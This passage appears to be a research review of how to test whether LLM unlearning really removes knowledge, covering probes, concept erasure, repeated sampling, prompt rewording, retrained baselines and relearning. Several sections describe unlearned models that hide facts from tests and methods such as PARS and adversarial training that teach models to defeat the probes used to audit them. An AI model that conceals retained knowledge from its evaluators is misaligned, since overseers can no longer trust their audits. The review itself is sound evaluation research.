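Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe reads information from the model's hidden states or just learns the task from its own training data. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every distinct word a random label and trained probes of the same design to predict those labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised each word's label. They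 called the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels its selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe learned meaningless labels almost as well as grammatical ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on grammar is therefore poor evidence about what ELMo encodes, even though it is about the same as the linear probe's 97.2%.

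Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the worry further. A model computes its hidden states from the input text, and two different texts almost never produce identical hidden states. In principle one can therefore work back from the hidden states $R$ to the sentence $S$, which means that for any property $T$,

$$I(T;R)=I(T;S)$$

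A model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a property of a sentence as the sentence itself does, whatever the model has learned. A probe can therefore return a fact the model never learned, so its success alone doesn't show that unlearning failed. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its hidden states for "When was Nikolai Abilov born?" differ from those for every other question. Someone with a list of authors' birthdays could build a probe that maps each question's hidden states to the right date.

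Hewitt and Liang favoured selective probes, which tend to be simple. Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. They argued for using the most accurate probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the hidden states, and for comparing its result with a baseline. When they did this for grammatical relations in English, the hidden states of the language model BERT supplied only 0.55 bits more than word vectors that ignore context, out of 4.48 bits in total.

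Control tasks have another weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other comparison suggested the opposite. The paper argues that success on random labels may not be due to the probe alone. The choice of baseline may matter less than the dispute suggests, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the labels and randomising the hidden states are equivalent controls.

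### Testing on facts the probe has not seen

Much of this worry disappears when the probe is tested on independent facts that were not in its training data. Hewitt and Liang imply this when they note that a probe can do better than chance on random labels only for words it met in training. If every test word had been new, even the larger network would have been guessing.

The same holds for birthdays. Let $Y$ be the answer to a test question $Q$, $D$ the facts used to train the probe, $U(\theta)$ the unlearned weights and $\hat Y$ the probe's answer. If the question and the training facts together give no clue to $Y$, then

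$$I(\hat Y;Y)\;\le\;I\big(U(\theta);Y\mid D,Q\big)$$

because the probe has no other source of information than the weights, the training facts and the question. Any accuracy beyond chance must come from the weights. The bound holds however powerful the probe is, so the experimenter can follow Pimentel and colleagues and use the strongest one.

A probe could be trained on the birthdays of 15 authors the model was meant to forget, then tested on five others from the same group. If it got two of the five birthdays right, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because guessing would do that well only about once in 13,000 attempts.

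Real questions are rarely this independent. A probe can learn which answers are common, or use one fact about an author to predict another. A control should therefore preserve the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the result. The real probes outperformed the control probes by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for TOFU would shuffle the birthdays among the authors. A probe that had learned only what birthdays look like would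 do equally well on the real and the shuffled dates.

### Facts that a probe misses

A probe reads hidden states, which depend on the prompt as well as the weights. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, trained linear probes on versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned the biology in WMDP. For the model unlearned with ELM (erasure of language memory), the probes became much more accurate when only the text around the questions changed. The weights were the same, so the low accuracy on the original prompts did not show that the knowledge was gone. For the model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles hidden states on purpose, the probes found nothing useful.

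Whether a probe finds information also depends on the probe's form. Suppose a hidden state works like the two-weight model, with two entries of 1 or −1 that are equal if an author was born in an even year and opposite otherwise. The product of the entries shows whether the year was even, but a logistic regression can't multiply them, and no choice of weights improves on assigning even and odd a probability of one half each.

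Researchers have studied this limit closely because they also want to remove information from hidden states, for instance to stop a hiring system from using an applicant's gender. This is called concept erasure. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the unwanted property and deletes the direction it uses:

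$$h\;\rightarrow\;h-\frac{w^{\top}h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

After one direction is removed, a new probe may find the property in another, so INLP keeps training probes and removing the directions they use until linear probes fail. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words every time. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same cleaned vectors still got 85.0% right.

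*LEACE* (2023) replaces this trial and error with a theorem. No linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the hidden states of every class have the same average. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's average loss can't be lower than if each hidden state were replaced by the average for its class. If those averages are all equal, the predictor has nothing to distinguish. LEACE makes them equal with the smallest possible change:

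$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW\big(h-\mathbb{E}[h]\big)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling.

In the example with even and odd years, both averages are already zero, so LEACE would change nothing. Multiplying the two coordinates would still reveal whether the year is even or odd. LEACE's guarantee also covers only convex losses, such as the log loss that logistic regression minimises, so a linear classifier can still beat chance in accuracy. In this example, a straight line that separates the state (1, 1) from the other three, and labels those three odd, classifies three of the four correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that AUROC can detect a difference in ranking between groups whose averages are equal.

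A similar guarantee against every possible probe seems infeasible. *LEACE* reports that erasure designed against one kind of non-linear probe tends to fail against others, and conjectures that general erasure is intractable without detailed knowledge of the process that generated the data. In the worst case, the hidden states could contain the information in encrypted form, like the intercepted messages in Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information.

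Concept erasure also changes hidden states as the model runs. It leaves in place the weights that put Abilov's birthday there, so even perfect erasure at one layer would not meet the information standard.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may pick up information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by using INLP to delete a property from BERT's last layer and measuring how well the model could still predict words. BERT got about 94% right before any deletion. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed.

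| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect the ends of phrases quite easily, but deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model's performance depended on the property.

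However, INLP is an imprecise way to do this. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment, INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17. Removal did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Some of the harm that Elazar and colleagues measured therefore probably came from removing other information, although their random control accounts for part of this.

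Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a fact, but the dispute over unlearning is about whether the model still contains it. If a probe finds Abilov's birthday in an unlearned model and deleting it leaves the model's answers unchanged, the model isn't using the date. A hidden fact is present but unused, so this result would not count against the probe. Amnesic probing would be more useful on the original model. If deleting the direction that the probe reads stops the original model from recalling the birthday, then the model relies on that direction to recall it. One could then look for the same signal after unlearning.

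### Letting each layer write its answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that ordinary probes are too easy a test of unlearning because they only choose among a few options. If unlearning disturbs just the ranking of the four answer letters, the model can fail a multiple-choice test even if it could still write out the answer. The team therefore trained generative probes in the experiment that accompanies their theorem on outputs and hidden states.

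Each probe is a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, attached to an earlier layer and trained to produce the correct answers from that layer's hidden states. The probes were trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%. At each step, the unlearned model processes the question and the answer so far, and the probe predicts the next token.

The experiments covered three models, each with its own test set. For TOFU, the researchers used Llama-3.2-1B and 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and measured how often a probe's answer implied the right one. For the MUSE news articles, they used Llama-2-7B and compared the probe's words with the original text or the expected keywords. For WMDP biology, they rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones for Zephyr-7B, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 4.

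On TOFU, probes recovered more information from the hidden states than appeared in the output for almost every unlearning method. Several methods reduced verbatim recall of news articles in the output to close to zero, but probes could still reconstruct a good deal of the text. NPO and two other methods left almost nothing in the output on WMDP, but the probes again recovered much more.

One of the news questions asks in which year, according to Elton John, the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After NPO, the model outputs 2004, but the probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, decodes 2005. After two other methods, the model outputs 2001 and 2000, and the probe again decodes 2005. The model seems to still encode the right year at layer 28 and change it in the last three layers.

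This example is vivid but weak, because John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and a model that was not trained on the article could infer the year of the stag party from that. The three unlearned models also came from the same original, so their agreement does not count as three independent results.

More surprisingly, generative probes recovered substantially more from RMU than from NPO, although RMU had scored lower on the multiple-choice questions (31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO) and earlier linear probes had found little in its hidden states. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes can miss what a model has memorised. But their own probe is also linear, since its output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to score each token. The difference in results must come from something else, such as reading many positions instead of one, giving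 partial credit for an answer, or learning from the forget set what such answers usually look like.

That last possibility is a problem for all three test sets. After unlearning, the probe is trained on 80% of the correct answers and the model's ordinary output layer is not, so the probe could score higher without finding any hidden memory. For Llama-2-7B, the probe has about 131 million adjustable weights. Testing on new questions prevents it from simply repeating memorized answers, but the questions aren't independent. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the data by question, not by author. A random split of TOFU would put about 16 of each author's questions in training and four in the test. A probe that learned from the training answers that Abilov comes from Kazakhstan could then guess Astana in the test. The news test is also small, with only 20 of its 100 knowledge questions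 left for scoring.

Probing a model never trained on the forget set would show how much these shortcuts contribute. Reisizadeh and colleagues probed the original and unlearned models but not a model of this kind, and they ran no control task. Models retrained without the forget set exist for both TOFU and MUSE. If probes scored 25 on an NPO model and 20 on a retrained model, most of the apparent leak would come from the probe itself. A score of 5 on the retrained model would instead be strong evidence that the NPO model's knowledge was hidden. For WMDP, where retraining is impractical, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could provide a rough baseline.

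The missing reference matters less for comparing methods, because every method was tested with the same kind of probe. It is a serious gap in the evidence that hidden states retain forgotten knowledge, because that claim depends on how high the scores are, not just on how the methods rank.

### How high an ignorant model can score

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one class of object, such as airplanes, from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They froze each network, trained a linear probe on its last layer's hidden states using all the classes, and tested the probe on new photographs of the forgotten class. They also included a retrained model in the comparison, and its score was very high.

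| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain objective | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

The retrained network in the last row had never seen an airplane, but it still reached 77.4% because the features it had learned for birds and ships also help to separate airplanes from everything else. Without that comparison, one would conclude that random-label training had hidden the class almost completely intact. On CIFAR-10, only the unlearned network's 15-point lead over the retrained one suggests a leftover from the original training. On CIFAR-100, the unlearned network scored below the retrained one, so the probe gives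 no sign that it retained anything.

A probe trained on some airplanes can recognise others, but training it on some authors' birthdays doesn't help it predict Abilov's. The baseline for birthdays should therefore be close to guessing. TOFU's questions probably fall between these two cases, which is why the retrained model is needed there.

Gao and colleagues also have stronger evidence that hiding is possible, and it doesn't depend on a probe. They repeated the unlearning on CIFAR-10 but allowed only the output weights to change. With random labels, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero, while accuracy on the others stayed at 93.4%. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the network had lost only the connection between its features and the label.

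Ordinary unlearning of the whole network had a similar effect: it turned the output weights for the forgotten class away from that class's average hidden state. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this by fixing each class's output weights to its average hidden state. With UNSIR, a method that uses artificial noise to damage what the network has learned about a class, fixing the weights lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 31.2%. They consider this better than retraining. But if the goal is to match a retrained network, the accuracy is too low, because airplanes would be easier to separate in a network that had never been trained on them.

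### Passing the probe one trained against

Probe scores are easiest to misread when a method has trained the model to defeat probes. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while a second network, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the first network's hidden states. The first network learned to make the adversary fail. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two groups of equal size.

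Elazar and Goldberg then froze the main network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the training. When the main network's task was detecting whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier reached 63.1%. The adversarial training had removed some of the information, since a classifier on the sentiment network reached 64.5% without it. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries removed somewhat more, but none removed all of it.

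This can happen because the main network is trained only to make the current adversary fail. Encoding the information in a form the adversary can't yet detect works as well as deleting it, and the adversary may never learn to detect it. A new classifier trained afterward may recover the information because the hidden states no longer change while it learns.

The same caution applies to PARS, which Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to defeat generative probes. On the news articles, it trains the model against probes at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30. For the stag party question, the model then outputs 2012, and the probe at layer 28 produces a meaningless phrase about Silicon Valley. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe this as genuine erasure at both levels, but the probe failed at a layer where PARS had trained the model to defeat such probes. A non-linear probe, or one at a layer left out of the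 training, would be a harder test.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* compares its measure of residual knowledge in hidden states with how well further training and direct editing of the model recovered unlearned material. Across models with up to 7 billion weights, the measure tracked recovery more closely than a standard test of how familiar a text is to the model. This suggests that such measures detect knowledge that remains in the model. But the correlation could also arise because a weak unlearning method does badly on every test, so it can't establish that a particular model with a low score has lost a particular fact.

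## What questions put to the model can show

A behavioural test needs only questions, whereas a probe needs access to the model's hidden states. The test also examines the same outputs that users will see. If an answer can't be guessed or found in the question, a model that gives it must have it in its weights. A wrong answer proves only that this question failed to draw out the knowledge.

A right answer is much stronger evidence that a model still stores a fact than a wrong answer is that the fact is gone. Suppose, for illustration, that unlearned models which still store Nikolai Abilov's birthday give it half the time when asked, and that models without it guess the right day once in 365 tries. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, a right answer raises the probability that the birthday is still stored to 99.5%, while a wrong answer lowers it only to 33%. A wrong answer is even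 weaker evidence when the unlearning method hides facts better. If models that store the birthday give it only 5% of the time, a wrong answer lowers the probability only to 49%.

A model can repeatedly fail to answer a question even when nobody has tried to make it forget the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes facts that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts, although a scorer using the model's internal states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

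A right answer doesn't always show that the model still holds the knowledge, because the prompt itself can carry information. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a test in which a computer searches for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. They estimated that the answers recovered with one such string amounted to about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained them.

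They then used a model they had trained on the test answers to search for a string, and gave the string to a copy without that training. That copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The search used only seven questions, so the string may just have helped a small model cope with the format. Still, searching with a model trained on the answers is a poor way to test whether another model has them. Asking a plain question, written without using the answer, avoids this problem.

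### Choosing an answer and writing one

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang et al., 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on the biology questions in WMDP, using both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Models unlearned with NPO and RMU scored about the same on multiple choice, at 28% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%. But 16% of the RMU model's open-ended answers implied the correct one, compared with 2% of the NPO model's and 70% of the original model's.

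NPO's 2% is less impressive than it looks. On one question both models chose the same wrong letter, and neither could write a sensible answer. NPO's answer repeated one fragment of text. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters to a similar level, whereas RMU had mainly changed their order. NPO also scored only 46% on a general knowledge test, against RMU's 60%.

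Open questions can also make a method look more effective than it is, because a model can decline to answer them. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both pictures and text and had learned about invented people. One method steered the model's hidden states towards refusal. When they no longer allowed the model to refuse, it chose the right answer from four options 45.8% of the time.

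One unlearning method has a part that lowers the probability of the answer and another that teaches the model to say it doesn't know. Without the first part, the model still refused convincingly, but when forced to choose an answer, it was right 50.0% of the time. With both parts, it was right 15.8% of the time.

Either multiple-choice questions or questions with written answers can be the harder test for a removal method. Multiple choice shows the model the right answer, so it may recognise a fact that it would not write out. But a method can also pass a multiple-choice test by disrupting only the model's choice of letter. The search strings that Feng and colleagues studied restored nearly all of the original accuracy when the researchers scored the most probable letter, but very little when they scored the text of the answers.

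### One answer and sixty-four

Many tests take one answer per question and always choose the most probable next token. In ordinary use, a model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so a less probable answer sometimes comes out. If a model gives Abilov's birthday with a probability of 5%, the usual test will never show it. Over 64 independent samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is

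$$1-(1-0.05)^{64}\approx 0.96$$

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, an earlier paper from the team behind the generative probes, turned this into a general measure:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer, from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak), so leak@64 is the expected score of the most revealing answer out of 64. To estimate it, they drew 200 answers to each question and averaged the highest score over every set of $k$ answers. This estimate varies less than one from a single draw of $k$ answers.

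Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the measure to RMU on TOFU in their later work on hidden states. The model's ordinary score, based on how often an answer implies the correct one, was 17.4 out of 100, and its score at 64 samples was 96.7.

This result is less damaging to RMU than it looks, because the original model, which had not unlearned anything, scored only 84.3 at 64 samples. RMU can't have taught the model facts about the authors it was meant to forget, so something besides memory must raise the score. One likely cause is variety, since a model whose answers vary has 64 chances to be right, while a model that confidently repeats the same wrong answer never leaks.

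A model sampled many times can give the right answer by luck. One that picked days of the year at random would name Abilov's birthday in at least one of 64 attempts about 16% of the time. The *Leak@k* paper gives a real example, a news question about which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the article still produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples, presumably because new route numbers tend to resemble old ones.

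A high score at 64 samples therefore means little without the score of a retrained reference model. Reisizadeh and colleagues report these reference scores, out of 100, for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU.

| Model | One sample | Most revealing of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 84.4 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 69.2 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9 | 49.6 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 56.5 |

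The retrained model scores 56.5 on authors it was not trained on. NPO scores 69.2, which is 46% of the way from the retrained model's score to the original's. With one sample, NPO is only 31% of the way. Repeated sampling reveals something that single answers don't, but far less than the rise in NPO's score from 20.6 to 69.2 suggests. RMU scores 96.7, which is 40 points above the retrained model, but this is harder to interpret because it is also above the original model's score.

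Counting how often the right answer appears would make better use of the samples. If 7 February makes up 5% of a model's answers and no other date exceeds 0.5%, anybody could pick out the birthday without already knowing it. If 3 May makes up 40% and 7 February 5%, the right date has leaked by the measure of leak@64, but someone who didn't know the birthday would choose 3 May. Comparing the 5% with the frequency in a retrained model would show whether the 5% reflects memory.

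### Questions that need a second step

A model may fail to state a fact and still use it to work out another answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a set of questions that test for this. If a model is supposed to have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the test asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. The forgotten fact is a step towards the answer here, whereas in Wu and colleagues' work on deep unlearning it was the conclusion.

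The benchmark has six kinds of question. Besides chains like this one, there are questions that require the model to rule out alternatives, apply a general rule to a case, reason backwards from a negated consequence, recognise somebody by another name, or identify what two things have in common. In Llama-3.1-8B, NPO reduced accuracy by 71.9% of its original level on direct questions and 60.6% on chains, but by only 31.4% on elimination questions and 26.8% on backwards reasoning.

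Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the answers that each method seemed to have made the model forget. The table gives the percentage recovered in Llama-3.1-8B, first by drawing five samples and accepting any correct one, then by changing the prompt to emphasise its key words. The task-vector method is the subtraction that Kodama and colleagues tried on small networks.

| Method | Fall in accuracy, direct | Sampling, direct | Sampling, multi-step | Prompt, direct | Prompt, multi-step |
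|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 42.4 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 62.5 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 49.2 | 59.1 | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 32.6 | 44.0 | 12.9 | 16.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | 78.1 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 59.7 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For five of the six methods, multi-step answers came back more often than direct ones. The researchers conclude that unlearning blocks direct access to a fact but leaves the deeper connections in place. That may be right, but multi-step answers can also be easier to guess. With five tries at naming a continent, a model that guessed at random each time among the six inhabited ones would succeed 60% of the time, about the rate at which NPO's multi-step answers came back. Elimination questions are also easier to guess because they rule out some answers. The model may also have stored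 the link between Louis Joseph and Europe separately. Qian and colleagues give no scores for a model that never learned the facts, so it is unclear how much of the recovery is memory.

The high rates for attention shifting in this table are weak evidence, because the method barely affected answers to direct questions. The few answers it changed were probably only slightly more likely than the alternatives beforehand. The result for Qwen3-14B is stronger, because attention shifting reduced direct accuracy by 56.5% and sampling recovered 96.0% of the lost answers. The right answer must have remained fairly probable, though no longer the most probable. Attention smoothing was not among the six methods, and this result is the closest to a sampling test of it.

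PALU, Zhai and colleagues' method, flattens the highest scores at the first tokens of a sensitive answer. It resisted recovery best in Llama, but the model's reasoning score fell by half. Its results in that model are also unclear, because the paper's text reports a forgetting score of 93.0%, while the table of results lists 21.0% for direct questions and at most 80.6% for any kind. In Qwen3-14B, sampling recovered 51.8% of direct answers after PALU.

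### Other wordings

Unlearning can depend on the wording of the questions used in training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports high error rates on the questions used for unlearning, but much lower ones on reworded questions about the same claims. Forgetting appeared strongest on true-or-false questions and weaker on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions.

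Jang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of prompt wordings. They tested eight unlearning methods across three model families, Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3, using the biology questions in WMDP. They varied both the phrasing of the questions and the text around them. In one unlearned model, their probes found knowledge only after the prompt was changed.

Of the eight methods, only ELM clearly failed. After ELM was applied to Zephyr-7B, one change to the text around the questions raised the model's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. With three other methods, including RMU, models stayed near their earlier scores and kept most of their general ability. With the remaining four, scores also changed little, but the models' general ability had declined, so some of their resistance may come from that damage.

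Jang and colleagues also checked whether correct answers were being missed because of formatting. A model might write an explanation or a refusal instead of the required letter, and still give the right letter the highest score among the four. They compared accuracy based on the written answer with accuracy based on those scores, and the two agreed closely. This makes that kind of hiding unlikely in general, but both measures come from the model's final layer, so their agreement is not evidence about earlier layers.

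RMU is a partial exception. Only 40% of its answers were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues counted every badly formatted answer as a 25% guess, which lowers the overall accuracy to about 31%. The 40% accuracy on correctly formatted answers could be a trace of old knowledge, or the model may have kept to the format mainly on easier questions.

RMU therefore passes tests that reword the question but does badly on tests that draw many samples. The choice of wording also matters, since Xiang and colleagues found that a model that passes in English may still answer in Chinese. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) audited six methods with five kinds of prompt and found that refusal-based methods were less robust than preference-based ones such as NPO. This fits the idea that a refusal hides an answer without removing it.

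### Scoring lower than an ignorant model

RULE's score of 2.9, which looks like the best of the TOFU results, indicates that the model still has some information about the answers it was trained to forget. RULE repeatedly samples the model's answers, adds the most revealing ones to the forget set and trains again. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the result as almost no leakage. But a model never trained on the forgotten authors would score 56.5, because some of its guesses would be right. To score 2.9, a model has to avoid even easy correct answers, which requires some information about what they are. General damage doesn't explain the low score, because the model did as well as the original on the retained authors. Attention smoothing had a milder form of the same effect, producing a model that reproduced news articles less well than the retrained model did.

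A model that avoids the right answer also reveals information about it when there are four options, as it did with the two possible founding years of the World Health Organization. A model that never picks the right option reveals 0.42 bits about the answer, and one that always ranks it last reveals all 2 bits. Chen, Wen and colleagues therefore ask that the right answer not regularly rank first or last. With their method, Qwen3-VL-8B ranked it first in 15.8% of cases, second in 30.0%, third in 30.0% and fourth in 24.2%. The 15.8% is rather low, but when they rotated the order of the options, accuracy was 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

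Gibberish answers are another reason not to treat a low score as proof that knowledge has been removed. On WMDP, a model trained with NPO never scored above 26%, even when more samples were drawn. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were nonsense. A model that only lacked the facts would still write fluently, so the nonsense shows that training has disrupted the model's output, but not whether the knowledge is intact or destroyed.

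A model that refuses questions about Abilov but answers those about other authors must recognise Abilov. Its weights therefore still distinguish him from other authors, unlike those of a model never trained on text about him. This doesn't prove that the model still stores his birthday. We learn even less from a model that refuses every question, because it would refuse whether or not it had the facts.

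An unlearned model that scores lower on the material it was meant to forget can be less like a model that never learned it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearned models with retrained ones on questions that none of them had trained on. In its main experiments, the models with the lowest accuracy on the forget set also agreed least with the retrained model, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.95.

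Good behaviour conflicts here with good evidence of removal. Chen, Wen and colleagues want a model to answer "I don't know", which is better for a user than an invented birthday, but a retrained model would usually give an invented one. A developer may reasonably prefer the refusal, but should then test what the model does when it can't refuse.

### What a sound test would include

Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information as possible to the model and should cover the ways people will use it, including free writing. Besides following these two principles, evaluators should put exactly the same questions to a retrained reference model.

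For TOFU, a good test could ask for the birthdays of 20 forgotten authors and draw 200 answers for each. A model with no knowledge of the birthdays that guessed evenly across the year would get about 11 of the 4,000 answers right. A model that gave the correct day 5% of the time would get 200 right. Real guesses are not evenly spread, and a model might repeat a date that happens to be correct for one author, so the experimenter should compare the unlearned and retrained models author by author.

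The experimenter should then test the same facts with multiple-choice questions, rotating the order of the options and giving the model no option to refuse. Reworded questions, questions in other languages and multi-step questions should follow, and the experimenter should choose all the questions before seeing any results. Asking about retained authors would show whether the model has stopped working altogether, while asking about authors in neither the retained set nor the forgotten set would show how it behaves when it has nothing to recall.

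An unlearned model that names more birthdays than a model retrained without them still has some of them. If it names fewer, or refuses where the retrained model guesses, it has learned to avoid them. If the two models match on every question, the developer has good evidence about what users will see, but the birthdays could still be in the weights, and a probe or a little further training might recover them.

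## Whether fast relearning shows that knowledge remained

Suppose an unlearned model can't give Nikolai Abilov's birthday, but a few minutes of further training bring it back. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus noticed a similar effect in his own memory. Lists of syllables he could no longer recite took him less time to relearn than they had taken to learn, and in 1885 he used the time saved to measure what he had retained. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces this idea to neural networks, which also relearn faster than they first learned. In studies from the 1980s and 1990s, training a network on some associations could restore unrelated ones that it had forgotten.

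For an unlearned model, the saving can be written as

$$S=1-\frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each $n$ is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a given score, and the reference is a model retrained without the forget set. If the unlearned model needs 40 steps and the reference needs 100, the saving is 60%.

Relearning tests often lack a baseline, a model that never learned the facts being tested. If the training text gives Abilov's birthday as 7 February 1952, any model trained on it will soon repeat the date, whether or not it knew the date before. Deeb and Roger point out that without a baseline, no particular number of training steps separates recalling a fact from learning it for the first time.

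Some recent studies compare unlearned models with models trained without the forgotten data. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a model trained without the forget set remains poor at completing the forgotten answers throughout relearning on a tenth of that set, which provides a baseline relearning curve for the unlearned models. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, treats recovery as evidence of leftover knowledge only if it exceeds that of a matched retrained model, and otherwise calls it "generic relearnability". *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that when trained on five forgotten examples, models from two unlearning methods reached 90% accuracy sooner than retrained models.

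If a model really does relearn a fact faster than it would have learned it from scratch, then something survived the removal, but not necessarily the fact itself. For example, a model might relearn Abilov's birthday quickly because it still recognises his name, even if it has lost the date.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on different facts from the ones they test. They start with independent facts, so knowing all but one doesn't help in guessing the last. They make a model unlearn all of them, then split them at random into a set $T$ for retraining and a set $V$ for testing. If retraining on $T$ brings back the answers in $V$, the weights must have held those answers, because $T$ doesn't contain them. The test relies on unlearning hiding all the facts in a similar way, so that uncovering some also uncovers the others.

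Their measure of an unlearning method $U$ is the accuracy on $V$ that the best possible attack would achieve:

$$\max_{\text{attack}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

An attack is any procedure that uses the unlearned weights and the facts in $T$. The average is over random splits, and a lower result is better for the unlearning method. Deeb and Roger tried only retraining, so another attack might recover more.

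They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets:

- Years asks when events happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975.
- In MMLU, the subjects in $T$ have little in common with those in $V$.
- WMDP-Deduped contains the 785 WMDP questions left after a strict filter removed questions that test skills or resemble one another.
- Random Birthdays pairs random names with random years of birth. The model has to learn these through extra training before it can unlearn them.

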